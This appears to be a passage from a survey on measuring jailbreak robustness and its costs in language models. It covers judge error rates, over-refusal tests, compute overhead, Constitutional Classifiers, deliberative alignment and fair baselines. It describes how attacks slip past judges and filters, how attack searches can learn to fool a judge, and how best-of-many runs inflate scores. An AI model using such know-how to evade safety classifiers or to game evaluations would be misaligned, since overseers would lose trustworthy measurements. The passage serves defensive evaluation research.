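$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This correction gives 50% for both systems in the table, but only if the researcher measures the error rates separately for each system. Applying one pooled correction to both would leave a false gap between them.

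False positives matter most for strong defenses, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge could count some of those failures as successes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak attack, discloses more about its judge than most papers do. Using 300 conversations labeled by two people, it estimates a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%. It puts the resulting expected error in the ASR at about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, however, the error is that small only when the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%. For a defense that blocked every attack, this judge would give an expected ASR of 12%.

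A judge's false positives inflate ASR more when an attack gets more tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of behaviors as broken if it had 50 independent chances to err on each. Best-of-N is especially prone to this error because it may submit thousands of versions of a request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that people agreed were harmful.

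### Garbled and partly compliant answers

A defense changes how a model writes as well as how often it refuses, so it can change the judge's error rates. Some defenses make a model produce nonsense when it would otherwise comply, and a search for refusal phrases counts all of that nonsense as successful attacks. A trained classifier may make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies made up entirely of special tokens because their judge counted them as harmful.

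Suppose one defense fails on 2% of behaviors and produces garbled text on the rest, which the judge wrongly flags as successful attacks 15% of the time. A second defense fails on 10% and plainly refuses the rest, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of those refusals. If the judge catches 90% of real successes against both defenses, the expected ASR is 16.5% for the first and 9.9% for the second, so the first looks worse even though it fails one-fifth as often.

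Judge errors can also make a defense look better than it is. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports that the judge from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, missed some replies that began with harmful content and then switched to a refusal or a lecture. The judge may have given too much weight to the end of the reply. If a defense trains a model to stop itself halfway, this kind of judge will undercount successful attacks, since the user has already read the harmful part.

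This may also help to explain an odd result in HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues found that ASRs fell when models generated longer replies, so they fixed the length for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that adding text to the end of a harmful reply should rarely make it harmless, and they suspect the judge is at fault. Short replies can make an attack look more successful than it was. Souly and colleagues describe a published excerpt of a GPT-4 reply that seemed to give dangerous instructions. When they tried to reproduce it, the full replies were vague or incoherent. An equal length limit is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

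Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an attack on two older Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of behaviors for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### How accurate judges are in practice

Recent measurements of judges' accuracy seem to conflict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labeled replies. On a mixed set of 400 replies, JADES was 92.3% accurate, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's judge 88.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and concluded that judges did little better than chance. In its tests, HarmBench's judge was only 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests.

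Most of the disagreement probably comes from which replies each study included. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excludes plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. Its accuracy tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Mu's 400 replies include refusals. On a second set without them, the prompted judge from JailbreakBench was still 85.5% accurate, but 35% of the replies it flagged were actually failed attacks, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still inflate the ASR.

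*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the better guide to whether a flagged reply is really harmful, but it can't show how many harmful replies the judge missed. Mu's figures are more useful for assessing overall accuracy, though they come from two fairly small datasets, and the team that built JADES also built one of them.

Neither study tested adversarially trained models, the models that matter most for a Pareto claim. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names circuit breakers' garbled output as an untested risk. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* did check its judges on attacks against both defended and undefended models. The accuracy of HarmBench's judge varied even within one paper, where it agreed with human labels on 82% of one set of replies and 90% of another.

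Taking a vote among several judges does not reliably correct their errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some behaviors and were still wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behavior instead of stopping at the first. Checking by hand is better when there are few enough results to check. Nasr and colleagues did this for all their attacks, because a search that uses a judge's score for feedback may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the defense.

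### Test requests that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, a test can't measure attack success if its requests are harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues include questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten "political activities" requests with OpenAI's policy from around the time of the study. They found one request that would clearly violate the policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly acceptable. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak.

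Harmless requests in the attack test set especially distort comparisons of robustness and utility. If 20 of 100 test requests are harmless, a model that answers only those 20 gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, while a model that refuses all 100 gets 0%. The second model scores as more robust because it over-refuses, which a utility test is supposed to penalize.

AdvBench, an older and still popular list of harmful requests, has 520 entries, of which 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so a defense can gain almost five percentage points by learning to refuse one topic. Some requests in other lists have no possible answer, which makes every model look safe. Souly and colleagues therefore built a list of 313 distinct requests that major models refused when asked directly. They checked that someone with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, so a judge has something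 definite to look for.

### AdversariaLLM and JudgeZoo

Software differences can change a score even when two papers name the same attack and judge. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a toolbox of 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges, JudgeZoo, which reproduces the setups of earlier papers and warns users when their own setup differs, for example in the language model that does the judging. A judge's accuracy with one model may not hold for another. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different model and say that nobody has independently checked the judge's accuracy in their setting.

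The toolbox also records the number of queries, the time and the computation that each attack uses. It counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample replies to it. GCG uses a lot of resources for the search and Best-of-N uses a lot for sampling, so a single total would hide this difference.

The toolbox paper reports several bugs in existing software. GCG, for instance, searches over tokens, but some token sequences can't result from any typed text, because the tokenizer merges characters on either side of a boundary into one token. Earlier tools checked the suffix by itself and missed merges with the surrounding text. Fixing this and related errors raised the measured ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, data and model weights.

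Researchers usually run prompts in batches to save time, but with a standard library, a model's output in a batch can differ from what it writes when it gets one prompt at a time. For R2D2, the two outputs matched for less than one token on average with the standard library, compared with about 110 tokens with AdversariaLLM's code. Someone who retested R2D2 with the standard code could have been judging replies that the model would not normally give.

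These tools make scores easier to repeat, but an exact copy of a judge has the same errors as the original. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that even standardizing the whole experiment does not make two methods comparable if the judge's error rates differ between them.

### What a paper needs to report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what an ASR measures, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add a detailed checklist. For a claim that one defense is more robust than another, the most important items are:

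- the definition of success, the judge's exact version and instructions, and the score threshold;
- whether the ASR counts replies or behaviors, and how the researchers combined results from several attacks or templates;
- the attack budget, including the number of tries and separate searches and the rule for stopping;
- the model's temperature, system instructions and limit on reply length;
- the ASR of plain requests with the same settings and number of tries;
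- the judge's true and false positive rates for each defense and attack, based on human labels of both flagged and unflagged replies;
- the full list of requests and the result for each one, which also lets readers estimate the sampling error of a small test set.

The final score should also come from a judge that did not guide the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used the same model to write or select prompts for some attacks and to grade the results, which they disclose as a limitation.

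The most useful data to release is the complete set of replies, including those from failed attacks. Other researchers can then apply a better judge to both methods, change the threshold, or calculate the attack success rate for fewer tries. Without the replies, they usually have to repeat the experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues had to do this for their own case study because reanalyzing the existing logs was not enough.

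## Measuring what a defense costs

To call a defense a Pareto improvement over the undefended model, researchers have to show that it made nothing worse. This is hard because a defense can do damage in several ways and each test of usefulness detects only some of them. Research on image classifiers also suggests that some damage may be unavoidable.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the argument with an invented task. A classifier has to predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

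$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Suppose the strong feature $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whose center is shifted slightly from zero toward the label. With $\eta=0.1$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But averaging cancels most of the noise, so the average of 900 weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

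An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.2 here, can move the center of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of these features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always close to $+1$ or $-1$, so the shift cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

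Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. They disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are nearly always right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The inputs look the same in both situations, so the classifier has to treat them the same way, however much training data it has. Each point of ordinary accuracy it gives up by following the strong feature gains it up to 19 points under attack.

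*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The weak features together are better evidence of the class than the strong one, so after the attack the input really does look more like a member of the other class, and the right answer has arguably changed. The paper acknowledges that this objection depends on how one defines an adversarial example.

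*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that the trade-off disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A function can then go from $+1$ at one class to $-1$ at the other while changing by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. Shifting an example by less than $r$ cannot change the function's sign, so a classifier that uses the sign is always right, even under attacks of that size. According to *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), common image datasets have enough separation for this.

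The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it. The highly robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard all lost ordinary accuracy, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) still describes the trade-off as widely observed. The paper disputes the usual explanation and proposes a training method that improves both accuracy and robustness over earlier adversarial training. For images, the trade-off looks more like a weakness of current training than a mathematical necessity.

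### Whether the argument applies to refusals

In the invented task, the attacker and the ordinary user both present inputs from the same two classes. By contrast, jailbreak tests use harmful requests and utility tests use harmless ones, so a defense could in principle change how the model responds to harmful requests without affecting its responses to harmless ones. This is difficult when the model confuses the two kinds of request.

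Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error covers inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error covers inputs that it gets right, but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. By analogy, a defense can keep harmful requests from crossing the boundary by moving the boundary toward harmless requests, which causes over-refusal. Alternatively, it can teach the model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which need not have a downside.

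Some harmful requests will be indistinguishable from legitimate ones however good the model is. A pharmacist and a poisoner may type the same question about a toxin, and a model that has only the text must answer both or refuse both. But this affects a narrow range of requests and is no reason for a model to get worse at history or algebra.

Unlike the attacker in the invented task, jailbreakers also need a useful answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, but only 32.3% when the researchers disguised the questions with one kind of jailbreak and 49% with another. Heavy disguise therefore makes the model's answers less accurate, although the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

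*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a reason to expect a trade-off in language models. It studies small changes to a harmful input that switch the model from refusing to answering, even though the model still represents the input as harmful. The paper traces these changes partly to standard model components, such as normalization, and derives a trade-off between removing them and keeping the model useful. This result holds only under certain conditions, so it does not show that every defense must make a model less useful.

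### What the utility tests detect

A defense can make a model's answers worse (*lost capability*), make it refuse questions it could answer well (*over-refusal*), or make it more expensive to run (*computing expense*). Most papers measure the first two with a few standard tests.

| Test | Contents | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Lost knowledge | Refusals, bad writing |
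| ARC | Multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a hard set | Lost knowledge and simple reasoning | Refusals, bad writing |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended conversations, scored by a judge model | Worse answers and failure to follow instructions | Refusals on sensitive topics |
| AlpacaEval | Everyday instructions, with a judge model comparing each answer to another model's | Less helpful answers | Refusals on sensitive topics, factual errors that the judge overlooks |
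| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process | Refusals triggered by alarming words | How often ordinary users meet a refusal, quality of answers |
| OR-Bench | A much larger, automatically written set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Refusals over a wider range of topics | Quality of answers, prompts that are not clearly harmless |

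Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The model doesn't write a reply, so it can't refuse. This probably helps explain the results Dékány and colleagues report for Zephyr 7B in *MIXAT*. The scores are percentages, and higher is better. "Plain harmless requests" are the 40 harmless requests worded like HarmBench's harmful ones.

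| | Undefended | R2D2 | Targeted LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| ARC, easy | 81.0 | 80.1 | 50.3 | 81.4 |
| ARC, challenge | 55.2 | 52.9 | 34.5 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench | 61.4 | 50.2 | 62.1 | 54.3 |
| Plain harmless requests | 100.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| XSTest | 98.8 | 33.6 | 93.2 | 74.0 |

With R2D2, the model answered 84 of XSTest's 250 requests, down from 247, and 12 of 40 plain harmless requests, down from all 40. Its MT-Bench score also fell by 11 points, but MT-Bench alone cannot show whether the model wrote worse answers or refused some of the questions. Its MMLU score changed by only 0.1 points, which is well within chance, so a paper that reported only MMLU would have shown no loss.

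Targeted LAT, by contrast, scores close to the undefended model or better on MMLU, MT-Bench and XSTest, but it lost 31 points on the easy ARC questions. Someone who reported only those three tests would have covered knowledge, conversation and over-refusal but missed this loss. On the harder ARC questions, its score fell from 55.2 to 34.5. Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, so the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Dékány and colleagues trained this version themselves and had difficulty tuning it, so it may not represent the method at its best.

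XSTest can overstate how much a defense affects ordinary users. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, one defense for Llama 2 7B reduced compliance with XSTest prompts from 72% to 30%, but compliance with everyday instructions only from 99.3% to 96.6%. XSTest is good for testing whether a model has learned to react to alarming words, but its score doesn't estimate how many users will get a refusal.

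### Seven defenses on seven models

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured capability, over-refusal and attack success for each of seven jailbreak defenses. They ran five of the defenses, which filter or modify the prompt, on seven models from 2024 or earlier. They tested the other two, which change the model's weights, only on models for which trained versions were available.

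To measure capability, the researchers took ten MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects and asked the model to analyze the options and answer in a set format, which makes refusals visible. One Llama model correctly answered a question about a computer-security term, then refused the same question once it had a defense. To measure over-refusal, they used 500 prompts, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. The source dataset labels half of these "controversial", so some of the refusals may be reasonable. To measure attack success, they combined 520 harmful requests with six attacks.

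The table shows some of the results, in percent, before and after adding the defense. Attack success is the average over the six attacks.

| Model and defense | Attack success | Accuracy | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B with SafeUnlearn | 56 → 4 | 48 → 49 | 11 → 40 |
| Llama 3 8B with CST | 2 → 3 | 66 → 62 | 19 → 95 |
| Llama 2 7B with ICD | 7 → 3 | 31 → 3 | 46 → 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with ICD | 34 → 11 | 77 → 82 | 9 → 13 |
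| GPT-4 Turbo with PAT | 34 → 33 | 77 → 80 | 9 → 6 |

SafeUnlearn, which trains a model to forget harmful knowledge, shows the same pattern as R2D2. It made Vicuna far harder to attack with no loss of accuracy, but false refusals nearly quadrupled. CST, which trains on artificial examples of safe behavior, made Llama 3 worse on all three averages, so the undefended model dominates the defended one.

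ICD adds an example of a refused request to the prompt. It performed very badly on Llama 2. Mai and colleagues read the replies and found that the model often refused ICD's example instead of answering the user. On GPT-4 Turbo, ICD cut attack success by two-thirds and improved accuracy, but false refusals rose by four points. The researchers suggest that defenses that modify prompts encouraged GPT-4 Turbo to reason for longer, since the average length of its reasoning grew by 34%.

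By these averages, PAT, which appends an optimized string to the prompt, is a Pareto improvement on GPT-4 Turbo. But the average attack success rate barely changed, and the success rate of one of the six attacks rose from 61% to 70%. A filter that looks for improbable text also had no measurable downside on any model, but only because it blocked nothing. All six attacks produce fairly readable prompts, which the filter doesn't catch.

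Accuracy gains need checking too. The accuracy of Mistral 7B v0.2 rose from 18% to 50% with SafeUnlearn. Mai and colleagues looked at the replies and found that the model had become better at giving its answer in the required format, not more knowledgeable.

The researchers also combine the three measures into one number, the USEIndex:

$$\text{USEIndex}=\sqrt[3]{\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success})\times(1-\text{false refusals})}.$$

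SafeUnlearn has the highest index at 0.65, slightly above no defense at 0.63, and CST has the lowest at 0.31. But the figure for no defense averages all seven models, while SafeUnlearn's covers two and CST's only one. Recalculated for matching models, the index rises from 0.49 to 0.65 with SafeUnlearn and falls from 0.81 to 0.31 with CST. Part of SafeUnlearn's increase comes from Mistral's better formatting. The index can also rise despite a serious loss on one measure, so a higher index cannot establish a Pareto improvement.

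The trade-off is common in the data from Mai and colleagues, who call it unavoidable. But its size varies so much between models that a stronger model or a better defense might avoid most of it.

### OpenAI's claim for deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) claims that its o1 model avoided a tradeoff between refusing too little and refusing too much, with "a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals". o1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it to recall the company's safety policies in that chain of thought and apply them to the request.

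OpenAI starts the training with a reasoning model that was trained to be helpful but not on any safety data. It puts the relevant policy into the model's instructions, generates replies that include reasoning about the policy, and filters them for quality. It then removes the policy from the instructions and trains the model on the filtered examples, so the model learns to apply the policy without being given it. Finally, in a round of reinforcement learning, another model with access to the policy scores the replies.

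OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a plot with XSTest on one axis and resistance to StrongREJECT's jailbreaks on the other. The jailbreak score is based on only the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request, which is much more demanding than an average over all of them.

OpenAI (2024) reports in its system card for o1 that safe behavior on a difficult set of harmful requests rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1, while compliance on XSTest rose from 92.4% to 94%. The safety improvement is large, but the XSTest improvement is only four requests out of 250 and could be due to chance. Even no change on XSTest would be a good result compared with the losses that other defenses have caused.

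The claim does not extend to every measure in the system card. On requests that combine text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, up from 48% for GPT-4o, but it behaved safely 96% of the time, down from 99%. When the attempt to trick the model came in a developer's message, o1 withheld a forbidden phrase 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. An earlier version, o1-preview, did better than o1 on both XSTest (97.6%) and the difficult harmful requests (93.4%).

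GPT-4o is also a different model and answers without a long chain of thought, so the comparison can't separate the effect of deliberative alignment from the effects of a more capable model or extra computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a range of attacks better when they spent more computation on reasoning, with no adversarial training for those tasks. There were important exceptions, but the result suggests that part of o1's robustness may come from computation that makes its answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI's plot doesn't show that added time or expense.

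In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains from more reasoning in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the chain of thought. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. Their training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They mainly target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

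*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a defense that differ greatly in how often they refuse requests. People spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that extracts detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

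The updated version reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, but the people in the 4,720-hour test had attacked an earlier version. The results of that test shouldn't be combined with the updated version's 0.38-point increase in refusals, because the researchers never measured both on the same version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter summary of the work, rightly reports the two versions' results separately.

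Sharma and colleagues first limited how often the updated version could refuse requests. For example, it could refuse at most five percentage points more of OR-Bench's requests than the unguarded model did. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits. This is a sensible method, but it means OR-Bench is no longer an independent test of the system. Refusals also rose more on chemistry questions than the average over all traffic shows.

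#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The last-generation system checks prompts and replies separately, which lets an attacker hide the meaning of a reply in the prompt. An *exchange classifier* reads both together. The cascade first runs a small exchange classifier on everything and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the internal states the guarded model has already computed. Vulnerabilities are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Lower is better in every column.

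| System | Computing cost relative to last generation | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system is a Pareto improvement over the last-generation system but not over the cascade, which refuses less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say the production system has the best trade-off, which is a reasonable judgment about priorities because it uses an eighth as much compute as the cascade.

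The robustness figures are uncertain because the production system's rate comes from a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If its true rate were the same as the cascade's, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about half the time. If it were the same as the previous generation's, they would still find at most one about 12% of the time. The evidence for the reduction in computation is much stronger.

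Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% figure measured the increase over an unguarded model, in a small sample of conversations and with a different constitution. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about 32%. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as a share of all production traffic, some of which may have been harmful.

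### Why computing expense belongs among the measures

Suppose a training method scores 80 on robustness and 90 on utility, while a filter scores 85 and 90 but adds 24% to the computing cost of every conversation. Neither dominates the other, and the better choice depends on whether five points of robustness are worth the extra money. A table that left out computing cost would make the filter look like a Pareto improvement.

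This matters most when one method adds a filter and another only changes the weights. A company pays for a filter for as long as people use the model, but it pays for training once, and the new weights cost no more to run than the old ones if the replies stay the same length. On a service that spends $1 million a month running a model, an overhead of 23.7% adds $237,000 a month, while the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its new system would add about $10,000. By comparison, Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with MixAT for about $11, although training a leading model would cost far more.

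A filter's cost also depends on its design. In a two-stage system, if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running each stage and $e$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses on average about 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on everything. The production system's probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055 times and accounts for the eightfold saving.

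The probe takes little compute because it reuses the guarded model's calculations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. But a probe requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that rents a model from someone else normally can't add one.

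Delay and total computation are separate measures, because a filter that runs alongside the model may use many processors without making the user wait. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak filters, therefore recommends reporting extra delay and extra use of graphics processors alongside attack success and false refusals. Mai and colleagues tested one defense that makes random changes to the prompt and found that it added 0.83 seconds on average. For robots and other physical agents, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the time a task takes with the filter by the time it takes without one. A filter that checks every action can limit how often a robot adjusts its movements.

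Many comparisons still don't report how much compute each defense uses. The plot in *TERM*, for example, leaves this out, although the seven rival defenses it includes all run at inference time and may need different amounts. Researchers could add a column for compute or give every method the same compute budget. An equal budget would also allow a comparison with simpler uses of that compute, such as giving an undefended reasoning model more time to reason.

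## Giving rival methods a fair test

Researchers who propose a new defense usually run the older defenses themselves, so they decide how those defenses are set up. They choose a base model, then either download a rival's released weights or repeat its training. If they retrain, they also choose the data, the number of updates and the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training. For the test, they choose the numerical precision, the way of sampling replies and the *chat template*, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. A single one of these decisions, most of which look harmless, can change a rival's score by more than the new method's lead.

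### Released weights or retraining

In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested two Llama 3 8B models trained with targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). They trained one themselves with the public code, and the other used the weights that LAT's inventors had released. All scores are percentages.

| | Undefended | LAT, released | LAT, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ASR | 90.0 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 25.0 |
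| XSTest compliance | 98.0 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 40.0 |
| MT-Bench | 73.3 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| ARC, easy | 79.1 | 73.1 | 57.9 | 80.4 |

The retrained model is much easier to break, but it answers harmless requests 21 points more often. So it is largely the same method at a different operating point. That can't fully explain the difference, because the retrained model also scored 15 points lower on easy science questions. The training itself probably went less well.

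MixAT is harder to break than either the released or the retrained model, but it also refuses more harmless requests than either. Its lead in robustness is 15 points over the released model and 42.5 over the retrained one. Its deficit on XSTest is 23.6 points against the released model and 44.4 against the retrained one. Dékány and colleagues report both comparisons, so readers can see how much the gaps depend on which version is used.

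They found no released LAT weights for Zephyr 7B, so they trained two versions that used different methods to preserve ordinary behavior. The version with a KL penalty complied with 93.2% of XSTest prompts but had a worst-case ASR of 97.5%, barely better than no defense. The version trained on harmless conversations had a worst-case ASR of 52.5%, but it complied with only 38.4% of XSTest prompts and scored 22.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Reporting only one version could therefore have made LAT look either ineffective against attacks or very damaging to capability.

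Released weights show a rival method as its inventors chose to present it, but they usually come from different training data and a different amount of training, so comparing released models can't show which training method is better. Retraining can equalize the data and the number of updates, but it risks training the rival badly. Where released weights exist, it is better to report results for both the released and the retrained model. It is better still to run every method at several settings and compare robustness at equal compliance, so that nobody has to choose one setting to represent the rival.

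### Which undefended model to compare with

A released model with a defense may have no counterpart that differs only in lacking the defense. R2D2, for example, was trained from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained for chat. Mazeika and colleagues call Zephyr 7B the natural comparison, but they compare R2D2's MT-Bench score of 6.0 with the 6.5 of Mistral's own chat model.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also gives R2D2 a 6.0, but it gives the Mistral chat model 7.6. Dékány and colleagues' scores work out to 5.0 for R2D2 and 6.1 for Zephyr. R2D2 therefore loses 0.5 points in HarmBench, 1.6 in Zou and colleagues' paper and 1.1 in Dékány and colleagues'. Zou and colleagues describe the decline as "over 8%", which is close to the decline in HarmBench, but the scores in their own table imply 21%. They may have copied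 R2D2's score from HarmBench. If so, their table mixes scores from two runs of a test that relies on a judge model.

### Chat templates and precision

Researchers often give multiple-choice questions to a model without its chat template, even though users always interact with the model through one. Dékány and colleagues did this in their main results and then repeated some tests with the template. The template hardly changed undefended Zephyr's MMLU score (56.2% to 55.6%), but it lowered R2D2's from 56.1% to 47.8%. R2D2 seems to have lost no knowledge when tested without the template, but it scores nearly eight points below Zephyr with it.

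For LAT, the template had the opposite effect. The released Llama 3 model scored 6.0 points below the undefended one on the easy ARC questions without the template, but only 1.1 points below with it. Either choice favors some methods over others, but testing with the template is closer to how people use these models.

The instructions inside the template can also affect the results. *AdversariaLLM* warns that a model trained with one system message may look more robust and more overcautious with that message than with another. Some templates insert the current date, so repeating a test on another day sends the model different text.

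Dékány and colleagues trained and tested most of their models with weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory. On Zephyr 7B, CAT's worst-case ASR rose from 67.5% with compression to 90.0% without it, while MixAT's rose from 15.0% to 22.5%. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the 4-bit default made CAT look better and so reduced MixAT's lead.

### Luck and the number of attempts

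Part of any gap between two methods is luck. Dékány and colleagues ran the same attacks three times on one released CAT model. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of behaviors, and the worst-case attack success rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. The main results use the first run, which was CAT's worst. MixAT's worst-case rate was between 12.5% and 17.5% in its three runs, far below even CAT's best. But a 20-point lead over CAT in a single run would have meant little, because CAT's own worst-case rate varied by 30 points between runs.

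Chance in training also affects results. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed all had a worst-case ASR of 12.5%, but their XSTest compliance rates were 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. The standard deviation of these rates is 12.8 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

This variation rewards whoever makes more attempts. Suppose an author trains a new method ten times, with settings that make no real difference, and reports the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

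$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z_1,\dots,z_{10})]\approx \mu+1.54\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma=12.8$, choosing the best of ten runs raises the XSTest score by about 20 points on average. A rival that gets one run gains nothing, so an author can win by 20 points without having improved anything. (Running the chosen model's test again would not reveal this, because the luck is in the weights. Training it again with a new seed would.)

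*MIXAT* tested different mixes of paraphrases and plain requests, and the results show how much tuning can matter. At the default mix of half and half, MixAT had a worst-case ASR of 15.0% on Zephyr 7B, and DualAT, its simpler variant, had 22.5%. DualAT's best result was 15.0%, with 70% paraphrases, and MixAT's was 5.0%, with 60%. MixAT therefore leads by four behaviors out of 40 when both methods are tuned, but has no lead when only DualAT is tuned.

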